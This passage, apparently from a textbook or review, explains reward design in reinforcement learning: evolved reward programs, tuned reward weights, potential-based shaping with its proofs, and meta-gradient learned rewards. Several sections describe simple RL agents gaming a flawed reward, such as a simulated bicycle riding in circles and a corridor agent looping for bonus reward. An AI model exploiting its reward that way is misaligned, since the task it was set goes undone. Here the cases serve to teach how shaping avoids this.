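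B contributed the thirst penalty even though its score was close to zero. It became a parent only because it was drawn against C in the tournament rather than A. Selection acts on whole programs, so a useful piece can easily disappear when the rest of its program is bad. Larger populations reduce this risk by keeping more copies and variants of each piece. Gulčíková's best results came from a population of 500 programs evolved for 15 generations.

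### Genetic programming and exhaustive search compared

Niekum used PushGP, a system that evolves programs written in a language called Push. Spector explains in *Genetic Programming with Push* that the language is meant for programs that evolve. It has almost no grammar, and instructions pass data to one another through stacks, one for each type of data. An instruction does nothing if its stack holds too little data, so a random sequence of instructions will still run.

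The first test gave the evolved programs the same two inputs as the exhaustive search, hunger and thirst. The best evolved reward scored higher than the best of the 3,240 rewards in the exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to precision, since evolution could use any number, while the exhaustive search could use only the levels on its list. The second test added the agent's x and y coordinates. Evolution with four inputs lagged behind evolution with two until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended with a slightly better reward. The coordinates may have helped the reward reflect that food and water are always in corners.

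Niekum then added two or four distractor variables, random whole numbers from 0 to 4 that were irrelevant to the task. They slowed evolution only a little. A program can leave such variables out, whereas in an exhaustive search four of them would multiply the number of entries in the reward table by 5⁴ = 625. This is the best evidence in the study that genetic programming copes with larger problems, but ignoring random numbers in a gridworld is much easier than finding the few relevant inputs among hundreds of related ones on a robot.

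*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) names three situations in which searching for a reward should be particularly useful. In the first, agents work in many different environments. A reward can then record what those environments have in common, such as the need to drink before eating, and leave each agent to learn where the water is. In the second, the environment changes during the agent's life, and a good reward helps the agent relearn. In the third, agents have short lifetimes and so little time to discover things for themselves. Niekum, Spector and Barto presented the approach again in a short conference paper in 2011.

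William Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes in his entry for the article that the improvement is statistically significant but seems slight when the environment stays the same, and that it is larger in changing environments and for short-lived agents. This is to be expected, because Q-learning eventually learns the task even from a mediocre reward if it has enough time and nothing changes. Langdon also points out that the programs used only decimal numbers, which made the method much like ordinary genetic programming with trees. The special features of Push therefore probably had little to do with the results.

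### Evolving only the weights

Genetic programming searches for both the terms of a reward and their weights. A narrower approach is to have a person choose the terms and search only for the weights. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) did this for a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. The reward had six terms: a penalty per step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a bonus for arriving. The task metric was whether the robot reached the goal.

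The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method for optimizing lists of numbers. It draws sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, tests them, and then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the sets that scored best. The search trained 1,000 agents for 5 million steps each, 100 at a time, and took 12 days. A second search then adjusted the sizes of the neural networks.

The resulting agent scored 0.90 on the task metric in the training environment, compared with 0.54 for an agent with hand-tuned settings. The gap was much smaller in three larger buildings that neither agent had seen, where the resulting agent had a success rate of 89% and the hand-tuned agent 86.5%. On a second task, path following, their success rates in the new buildings were 98.7% and 88.3%, respectively. The hand-tuned robots tended to alternate between driving forwards and backwards, which made them twirl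 and take longer routes. Some of the improvement may come from the new network sizes rather than the reward.

The weights do not look like a person's judgment of what matters. In the reward for reaching a goal, the penalty is 0.446 for a step and 0.120 for a collision, so a crash is penalized less than a fifth of a second of driving. In the reward for following a path, with the same robot and sensors, the penalty is 0.0351 for a step and 34.158 for a collision, as much as for 973 steps. Other terms also discourage collisions, so neither collision penalty has to be right or wrong by itself. These numbers happened to produce a good agent, but they don't measure how bad a crash is.

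Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to four simulated bodies: an ant, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to run and one that has to stand up. Each comes with a standard reward of three or four terms for progress, effort, impact and staying alive. They searched for new weights that would make the agent travel as far or rise as high as possible. They call the search evolutionary, but it chose which weights to try next using a statistical model fitted to predict an agent's score from its reward weights, and it involved no crossover.

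Their comparison used up to 1,000 training runs to tune the reward and up to 1,000 to tune the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate. With SAC, a common algorithm for continuous movements, tuning the reward gave better results on all four tasks. On the running humanoid, the task metric improved by 489%. With PPO, tuning the reward did better only on the walker and the running humanoid.

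The best weights also differed between algorithms. For the running humanoid, the SAC search weighted speed 2.7 times as heavily as impact, while the PPO search weighted impact 4.3 times as heavily as speed. This difference doesn't prove reward overfitting, since quite different weights may work equally well, but it would be unwise to copy either set into a project that uses the other algorithm.

An evolutionary search can suffer from sparse feedback just as an agent can, so its choice of metric matters. In one task, a humanoid had to stand up, which meant reaching a height of about 1.4 metres. Few agents managed this. Many levelled off at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. A metric that counted only full standing would have scored all these agents as failures, leaving the search no way to separate promising weights from hopeless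 ones. Faust and colleagues therefore used height itself as the metric.

Tuning weights is much easier than searching for whole programs, because almost any weights on sensible terms give the agent some guidance. But tuning can't add a term the designer left out. If the Hungry-Thirsty template had contained only a term for hunger, tuning could not have added a penalty for thirst.

### Evolved programs as rewards for neural networks

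Niekum's agents stored their knowledge in a table, but Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved reward programs for agents with neural networks. Each program was a tree with at most three layers of operations, which included arithmetic, sines and cosines, maximum and minimum, and an if-then-else gate. The population had 50 members. In the main experiments on simulated bodies, half of the members learned by reinforcement from their own evolved rewards. The other half were neural networks that evolved directly, through random changes to their weights, without a reward at each step. All the members shared their experience, and the one that scored best became the final agent.

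After 150 million frames of training, this mixture did better than a population of directly evolved networks on three of four simulated bodies. Populations in which every member learned from an evolved reward failed to find a good policy on these tasks, but they reached the maximum score on two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs much more experience than an algorithm that receives an ordinary dense reward.

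These results make it hard to tell how much evolving the rewards contributed. The mixed population had reward programs and members that learn by gradient, while the directly evolved population had neither. A third population, with random reward programs that never evolve, would have separated the two effects.

The method's main attraction is that people can read the rewards. Sheikh and colleagues print an example for PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter has to avoid the floor, the ceiling and oncoming blocks. The reward function has 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in the neural networks of a rival method. They say it is easier to trace and debug, but don't claim to understand it.

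Tracing it leads to a surprise. The last step returns the smaller of two numbers. One is a tenth of the agent's action code, and the other is 1 if two intermediate results are exactly equal and 0 if they are not. The first intermediate result is never above zero and the second never below it, so they can be equal only if both are zero, which requires an action code of 0. The whole program therefore reduces to this:

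reward = the smaller of 0 and (action code ÷ 10)

If the game numbers its two actions 0 and 1, as is usual, the reward is 0 in every state and an agent cannot learn anything from it. The listing may contain a mistake, or the networks may have kept learning while the programs changed, so that the last program attached to a good agent was not the one that had trained it. A person can find the problem by working through the program by hand, but with 22 operations it is easy to miss that the reward does nothing.

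Gulčíková's 2025 thesis compares an evolved reward program with random programs. It adds the evolved program's output to CartPole's own reward, which is 1 for each step the pole stays up. The other agents trained with no extra reward, a hand-written one, or the best of 75,000 random programs. The hand-written reward was 1 − (|θ/0.2095| + |x/2.4|)/2, which is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is in the centre. The random programs used the same primitives and fitness function as the evolved ones, but without selection, crossover or mutation.

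With PPO, the agent with the evolved reward learned the task within 20,000 steps, about 15 times faster than the agent with no extra reward. It also kept its skill, while the agent with the best random program learned quickly but occasionally relapsed. With DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the hand-written, random and evolved rewards all worked about equally well. CartPole is an easy task, and 75,000 attempts are a lot for a formula with four variables. Evolution should have a larger advantage over random search on harder tasks, where good formulas are rarer, but the thesis does not test this.

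Its tuning experiments suggest the same. For the same number of training runs, 500 programs over 15 generations did better than 250 programs over 30 generations. One explanation is that a large first sample matters more on this task than many rounds of improvement.

One of the evolved rewards is short enough to understand:

reward = θ × (θ − ω − ω) = θ² − 2θω

The second part, −2θω, has the most effect on the reward. It is positive when the pole is leaning to one side and swinging back towards the middle, because θ and ω then have opposite signs, and negative when the pole is falling further. At a lean of 0.1 radians, for example, swinging back at 0.5 radians per second gives a reward of 0.11, and falling at the same speed gives −0.09. The θ² term slightly rewards leaning. A human designer would probably have left it out, but it never exceeds about 0.04 before the episode ends.

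Gulčíková then used this formula in seven altered versions of CartPole, with longer, shorter, heavier and lighter poles, a heavier cart, and stronger and weaker gravity. New PPO agents learned all seven, as well as the original. Without the extra reward, agents failed to learn the versions with the short pole and weak gravity. The formula probably transferred because swinging a pole back towards the middle helps at any length or weight. The hand-written reward might have transferred just as well, but Gulčíková didn't test it on the altered versions.

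### Readable programs and useless ones

Genetic programming needs only a score for each candidate reward function. The task metric can be a count of goals or a success rate, and the reward can contain if-then rules, even though small changes to either may have no effect or a sudden large one. A method that follows a gradient needs a smoother relationship between the reward function and the score, but the gradient gives the search a direction, which mutation lacks. For example, Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, worked out how an agent's fitness responds to small changes in its reward function and used this to guide their search.

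Most reward functions guessed at random are bad. Muszyński and colleagues counted the bad ones in a small problem based on the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three parts: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. The reward for having the ball in each part could be 0 or 1, which makes eight possible reward functions. The agent learned next to nothing from four of them. Two of these gave the same reward everywhere, and the other two rewarded the agent when the ball was behind its own paddle and in one other part. All eight were built from meaningful pieces that a person had chosen, so the useless share is likely to be far higher in a search that combines sines, constants and coordinates at random.

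Muszyński and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for reward functions with three different goals. When the goal was to win, the search selected a reward for having the ball behind the opponent. When the goal was to keep the ball in play as long as possible, it selected a reward for having the ball anywhere except behind the agent's own paddle. When the goal was to lose, several reward functions tied, and a random tie-break selected one that was 0 everywhere. This reward did well because an agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point.

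Useless programs harm the search most at the start, because if every agent in the first generation scores zero, tournaments pick parents at random and evolution does no better than guessing. Designers can avoid this by using a metric that gives partial credit, as Faust and colleagues did with height, or by including a few hand-written rewards in the first population, an option in Gulčíková's software. They can also restrict the primitives to quantities that matter for the task. All three remedies use human knowledge, so in practice a search that starts from raw variables is not fully automatic.

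Random mutation also changes a program without regard to its purpose, so it is as likely to replace hunger with thirst in the wrong place as in the right one. Recent methods use a language model for this step, which can read the program and a description of the task. In *R^2E* (2026), the model receives the two best reward functions so far and writes a new one that combines and alters their parts. In *InterEvolve* (2026), a method for humanoid robots that move objects, a language model revises the terms of the reward, while CMA-ES, the method that Chiang and colleagues used, tunes the numbers.

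## When does extra reward speed up learning without changing the task?

A shaping reward is added to the task's own reward to guide the agent while it learns, whereas Niekum's evolved programs replace the task's reward. As with any dense reward, the agent may hack it. This happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where the agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected reward for about half of each circle, while it was getting closer to the goal, and received no penalty for the other half.

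Klassen (2016) quotes this episode in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduces the problem to a corridor of four cells leading to a goal. Each step between cells gives a reward of −1, the step from the fourth cell into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. An agent that walks straight from the first cell to the goal receives −3 + 100 = 97.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward between cells. The straight walk earns 106. But a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each lap of one step forward and one step back earns 1. The agent can always increase its return by doing another lap, and if it never goes to the goal, it collects 500 in 1,000 steps.

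Discounting can hide the fault from a designer who tests the bonus only at γ = 0.99. At that setting, the endless loop has a return of about 51 and the straight walk about 103, so the best policy still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop has a return of about 501 and the straight walk about 106, so the best policy no longer goes to the goal.

### The potential function

The remedy is to charge the agent for a step back exactly what it received for the step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

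F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that an agent trained on the task reward plus F has the same best policies as one trained on the task reward alone, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ.

In the corridor, potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 for the four cells and 0 for the goal give the same extra reward of 3 for each step forward, but they also subtract 3 for each step back.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With the bonus | With the potential |
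|---|---|---|---|
| One lap, forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten laps, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 to both trips to the goal, so the straight walk still scores 20 more than the trip with ten laps. The bonus adds 9 to the straight walk and 39 to the trip with ten laps, which then scores 10 more.

The proof takes one line. Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

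[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only those for the first and last states remain. If the task never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials don't grow without limit. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. As Klassen points out, this holds for mediocre policies too. An agent that falls slightly short of the best return in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original.

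The factor γ in front of Φ(s′) is easy to forget, but without it the terms don't cancel completely. Each visit to a state leaves a discounted remainder of (1 − γ)Φ(s), so the agent can gain by staying in states with high potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the task unchanged. Another bonus may well be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer must know something about that environment to show this.

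*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) contrasts this method with direct shaping, in which the agent receives Φ itself at each step instead of the improvement in Φ. The Hungry-Thirsty experts who scored each state by how good it was had written reasonable potential functions but mistakenly used them as rewards. One expert's rewards, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], kept the agent at the water. If the expert had used these numbers as potentials on top of the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], the agent would have gained 1.3 for its first drink and, without discounting, nothing for the drinks after that, and the best policy would still have been to go and eat.

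### Where episodes end

The proof relies on the last term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinking to zero, but most training uses episodes that stop after a limited number of steps. The term then remains, and its value depends on the state where the agent's actions lead it to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from a state whose potential is 0. One exit earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, they are worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it almost always is in practice.

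The solution is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested omitting the shaping reward on the last step, but this fails because the same misleading difference can occur one step earlier.

The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. In the 200-step version of Hungry-Thirsty, the potential must be zero at step 200 wherever the agent is, even though the same state keeps its usual potential at step 100. If a designer uses closeness to a goal as the potential and forgets to set it to zero at the final step, the agent is rewarded for being near the goal when time runs out.

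### Potentials that change during training

Automatic methods often revise the potential while the agent is learning, and researchers used to think that the agent could not settle until the potential had. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this is unnecessary. The guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent is there:

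F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The number added on arrival in a state is still the number subtracted on departure, so the sum cancels as before.

They tested this with potentials that could not help. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 at the end. In one version, each cell got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random number lay between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, which on average drew the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, as they did without shaping, but took longer to learn it.

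With several agents, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on a game that rewards coordination. Without shaping, the pairs learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. They learned it more often with random potentials, because these changed how the agents explored.

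Many modern training systems use experience replay, which means they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against mixing old and new potentials when recomputing stored rewards. Suppose a state's potential has risen from 3 to 5. If the program adds the new 5 for arriving and subtracts the old 3 for leaving, the agent gains 2 per visit (ignoring discounting), and riding in circles earns reward again. Using the current potential for both terms avoids this, but each revision then slightly changes the problem the learner faces.

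### Shaping as a first guess

What does a shaping reward of this kind actually do to the learner? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for Q-learning with a table. Each update moves Q(s, a) by the learning rate times an error. With shaping, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Now take a second learner that gets no shaping reward but whose table starts higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Its error is

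r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. After the same experience, both tables change by the same amount, so they always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. A learner that chooses by comparing action values, as nearly all do, therefore behaves the same way in both cases.

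A designer using a table can therefore skip the shaping reward and write the potential into the table before training starts. A neural network has no entries to fill in, so a shaping reward can still be useful there. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also fails for potentials that change during training, because initial values cannot reflect later changes.

This result explains why Niekum did not search for shaping rewards of this kind. A potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent replaces with what it learns from experience. In Niekum's words, shaping rewards can be "learned away", whereas a reward that defines a new problem continues to influence the agent.

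The thirst penalty of 0.04 per step in Hungry-Thirsty shows the difference. A potential could subtract 0.04 once, when the agent becomes thirsty, and would have to add it back when the agent drinks. The permanent penalty encourages the agent to drink throughout its life, which a potential cannot do. But no theorem guarantees that the optimal policy under a permanent penalty will still include eating.

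### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem guarantees that shaping with a potential preserves the optimal policy, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. For example, a potential that is the same in every state meets the theorem's conditions, but without discounting it adds zero reward at every step and so can't speed up learning.

A potential based on a good guess of each state's value helps the agent learn faster. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and received a reward of −1 per step. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since a step towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, they estimated the number of steps left from each square as its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. On a 10 × 10 grid, the starting corner is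 18 moves from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. Agents learned faster with this potential, and also with half of it.

A poor guess slows learning. Wiewiora pointed out that shaping amounts to choosing a starting table, so earlier results about starting tables apply to it. The time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are below the true ones, but it grows only polynomially if they are above the true ones and the environment involves no chance.

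The same distance-based idea can fail on a slightly different task. Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, γ is 0.99, the learner's table starts at zero, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. An agent five steps from the goal faces a wall and must step back to get around it. If it pushes against the wall, it stays where it is and receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05. If it steps back, it receives 0.99 × (−6) + 5 = −0.94. Pushing looks better, so the agent keeps pushing until random exploration takes it around the wall.

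Adding 20 to the potential of every non-final state fixes this problem without changing the best policy. Pushing now gives an extra reward of 0.99 × 15 − 15 = −0.15, so its value in the table falls with each attempt until the agent tries another action. Using the original potentials was equivalent to starting the table below the true values, which lie between 0 and 1, while using the new ones is equivalent to starting it above them. A designer who relies only on the theorem would regard the two potentials as equally good.

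### Learning a potential from a family of tasks

The best potential for a state is V*(s), the return that the best policy earns from there. In the corridor, V* is 97, 98, 99 and 100 for the four cells. A step forward from the first cell then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and a step back from the second earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved the general result in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*. With V* as the potential, the best action in any state has an expected reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent can recognize a mistake immediately.

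Unfortunately, anyone who knows V* has already solved the task. Zou and colleagues therefore learned a potential from many related tasks and used it on new ones, an approach known as meta-learning. Ideally, they would choose the weights θ of a neural network Φ to minimise

average over tasks i of ‖Φ(s; θ) − V*ᵢ(s)‖²

They don't know V*ᵢ for any task, so they let Q-learning estimate it. Their network has two outputs, a value V(s) for each state and an advantage A(s, a) for each action, which combine into

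Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, b)

The best action in a state has the largest advantage, so for that action the last two terms cancel and Q equals V(s). As Q approaches the true values, V therefore approaches V*, and it can serve as the potential. The training procedure repeats three steps:

1. It draws a batch of tasks and collects experience in each, using the current network with some random actions.
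2. For each task i, it takes one Q-learning step from the shared weights θ, which gives weights φᵢ adapted to that task.
3. It adjusts θ to reduce the average of ‖Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; φᵢ)‖² over the tasks, so that the shared network moves closer to all the adapted ones.

On a new task, the resulting potential can stay fixed and shape the reward for any learning algorithm, even one with a different set of actions. If the actions are the same as before, the whole network can also keep learning. Training then alternates between improving A with the shaped reward and improving V, so the potential adapts to the new task while the agent solves it.

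The first experiments used CartPole with poles of random length between 0.25 and 5 and a maximum reward of 200 per episode. The procedure ran for 500 rounds of ten tasks each. On 40 new poles, the adapting version reached 200 after four gradient steps, while MAML, a standard meta-learning method, needed eight. Both started from the same learned weights, so the difference comes from the shaping.

A fixed potential also helped agents that started from scratch. A new DQN agent with shaping reached a return of 200 in a period in which one without shaping did not. The potential also worked for DDPG, a different algorithm that could choose any force, although it came from tasks with only two possible pushes. Without shaping, DDPG's returns at first fell below 25.

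Zou and colleagues next used grid mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They trained on 800 open maps of 10 × 10 squares and, separately, on 4,000 maps of 8 × 8 squares in which each square had a 20% chance of being an obstacle. In both cases, agents learned faster on new maps with the potential. On unseen maps, plots show the potential rising towards the goal, though not perfectly evenly.

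The agents trained from scratch without shaping had no access to the practice tasks, so comparing how fast agents learn a new task leaves out the training spent on practice. The method needs 500 rounds of CartPole tasks before it can help with a new pole, which is worthwhile only if many similar tasks will follow. A network also outputs a nonzero value for nearly every state, including one in which the pole has just fallen, so anyone using it as a potential needs to follow Grześ and set the final state's potential to zero.

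### Potentials that follow the agent

Bahrpeyma reviews recent methods that seek potentials from sources other than a family of practice tasks. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own value estimates to refine the shaping reward as those estimates improve, an idea that Grześ and Kudenko tried in 2010. Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to update the potential based on preferences between recorded attempts.

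Many agents receive curiosity bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, and these bonuses can change which policy is best. Forbes and colleagues (2024) convert them into potential form by setting each state's potential to the total bonus the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards.

Bahrpeyma is cautious about how far the old guarantee extends to these methods. If the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the theorem can at most apply to a much larger problem whose states include the learner's full internal state. This does not establish that the best policies of the original task are unchanged. There is also no general result on how quickly a potential can change before it destabilizes a neural network that is learning from it. Meta-gradient methods learn shaping rewards by following the derivative of the task metric through the agent's learning step. They do not use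 the potential form and have outperformed potential-based shaping in some tests.

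## How can shaping rewards be learned while the agent trains?

Some methods train a single agent on the task reward plus an extra reward, and adjust the extra reward as the agent learns. A neural network usually computes the extra reward from the state and action. Evolutionary search, by contrast, trains a new agent for every candidate reward.

This is a two-level version of the reward design problem, in which the inner and outer searches run side by side. The agent adjusts its policy to get more of both rewards together, while another procedure adjusts the extra reward so that the agent gets more of the task reward alone. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, η for those of the extra reward, and r for the task reward, the problem is:

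inner level: θ(η) = the θ that maximises the return on r + r_η

outer level: choose η to maximise J(θ(η))

The task metric here is J, the expected return on the task reward, so any fault in the task reward carries over to J. If the extra reward encouraged an agent to ride in circles and so reach its goal less often, J would fall, and the outer level would tend to reduce that reward. A potential function rules out this kind of harm in advance, whereas a two-level method has to detect and correct it.

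### The meta-gradient

The outer level needs to know how a small change in η would affect J. The extra reward affects J only by changing what the agent learns, so the calculation has to pass through the agent's learning step. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived it for agents that learn by policy gradient. Such an agent tries an action a in a state s and makes it more likely in proportion to the return that followed:

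θ′ = θ + α (G + G_η) ∇log π(a|s)

G is the task return after the action and G_η the extra return. The last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α is the learning rate. By the chain rule, the effect of η on J is the product of two derivatives:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The derivative dJ/dθ′ is the ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, taken at the updated policy. In the update formula, only G_η depends on η if the old θ counts as fixed, so the other derivative is

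dθ′/dη = α (dG_η/dη) ∇log π(a|s)

The product dJ/dη is the meta-gradient. The outer level adds β times the meta-gradient to η, where β is the outer level's learning rate, and the agent continues training with the new reward.

For example, a thirsty agent in a simplified version of Hungry-Thirsty stands at the water and makes one decision. It drinks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise wanders off. If it drinks, it later eats once and gets a task return of 1; otherwise its return is 0. The extra reward has a single parameter, η, which is the amount the agent gets for drinking. Both θ and η start at 0, so p starts at 0.5, and both learning rates are 1.

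1. The agent drinks and later eats. For drinking, ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5, so θ′ = 0 + (1 + 0) × 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of drinking rises to 0.622.
2. Raising η by a small amount would have raised θ′ by half that amount, so dθ′/dη = 0.5.
3. J equals the probability of drinking, whose slope at θ′ is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.235 × 0.5 = 0.118, so η rises from 0 to 0.118.

The next time the agent drinks and eats, its return is 1.118, and its policy moves further towards drinking than it would with the task reward alone. If drinking had led to less food, the slope in step 3 would have been negative and η would have become a penalty.

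The example uses the exact slope of J, but a real program has to estimate it. From one new episode, the estimated slope is 0.378 if the agent drinks and 0 if it wanders off. The resulting meta-gradient is either 0.189 or 0, which averages to the correct value but never equals it. Real episodes have hundreds of actions and much more noise. Zheng and colleagues reduce the noise with a network that predicts the task return. They also reuse the episode that produced θ′, reweighting its actions by how likely they are under the new policy, so each update needs one episode instead of two.

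The estimated slope also stays at 0 until the agent succeeds. If the agent always wanders off, every task return is 0, so η never changes. A meta-gradient can make better use of occasional successes, but it can't adjust the reward to help the agent reach the first one.

### From planning agents to learning agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced the idea in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010). As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the agent looked ahead with a fixed planning procedure instead of learning a policy, and the reward was a parameter of that procedure. The planner's choices changed smoothly with the reward, so the method could adjust the reward by following the gradient of the task return as the agent acted.

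In the same year, Dabney and Barto applied gradients to a learning agent. Their agent kept a table of action values, and they traced the effect of each reward through every update of the agent's lifetime, working backwards from the last step. After each lifetime, they changed the reward and started a new agent. On Hungry-Thirsty, they began with random negative rewards and needed more than 100 lifetimes. The learned reward came close to the best one from the exhaustive search, and the computation took minutes. A hand-written reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise did slightly better than the learned one, so the game left little room for improvement.

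The version with boxes in place of food and water gave a better result. After 30 lifetimes, the learned reward led to a total score of 13,833, compared with 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple hand-written one. With the learned reward, agents learned very quickly for some placements of the boxes and hardly at all for others. The metric was total food over a lifetime, and the gains from the fast learning outweighed the losses elsewhere.

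Dabney and Barto also lacked successes to learn from. Under a random reward, an agent in Hungry-Thirsty often never ate, so there was no gradient to follow. When this happened, they changed the reward at random, mostly for the actions the agent had taken most often, and tried again. Their gradients also tended to become very large or close to zero as they passed back through thousands of steps.

Zheng and colleagues avoided such long chains by looking back through only one update, which made the method practical for neural networks. They tested it on 15 Atari video games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Adding a learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm trained on the game score, improved results in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. In 13 games it also did better than adding a constant bonus for staying alive.

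These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while the baseline kept its default settings. Their tests on five simulated bodies are fairer, because they used the same settings for all five. They made the task reward sparse by giving the agent the accumulated total every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward improved PPO on four bodies and made it worse on the fifth, a four-legged ant.

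They then withheld the task reward from the policy and trained it only on the learned reward. The agent did about as well as with both rewards on three of the five bodies, worse on one and better on another. A bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it gives the agent no reason to move forward. The learned reward evidently contained a good deal of information about the task.

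It is hard to tell what the learned reward for an Atari game has captured, because it is a network that reads raw screen images and has no named terms to inspect. Zheng and colleagues recorded its outputs over 100,000 steps of play and found that the reward for the same action usually varied from moment to moment, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

### Learning how far to trust a person's advice

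One way to keep the reward readable is to have a person write it and learn only how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply a given shaping reward f by a learned weight z:

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

The weight can differ for every state and action. A weight of 1 leaves the shaping reward unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. Hu and colleagues compare three ways of calculating how the weights affect the policy. The first gives the weights to the policy network as an input, which makes the policy's derivative with respect to them easy to calculate. The second computes the meta-gradient through one policy update, treating the policy before the update as fixed. The third also keeps a running record of how earlier weights influenced that policy.

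They first tried good advice on CartPole, with a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The advice was a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is leaning. In the version with two possible pushes, PPO alone levelled off at about 170 steps out of 200, while PPO with the advice came close to 200. In the version with continuous forces, the learned weights rose from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8. But adding the advice without learned weights also worked well, so learning them brought little benefit here.

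The weights mattered when Hu and colleagues reversed the advice, giving the agent −0.1 for each push that would help. Agents that used this advice unchanged never learned to balance the pole for long. With continuous forces, both meta-gradient versions balanced it for about 180 steps, close to PPO without advice, and the version with weights as an input reached 130. With two possible pushes, the meta-gradient versions did better than PPO without advice. They had learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for helpful pushes into a bonus.

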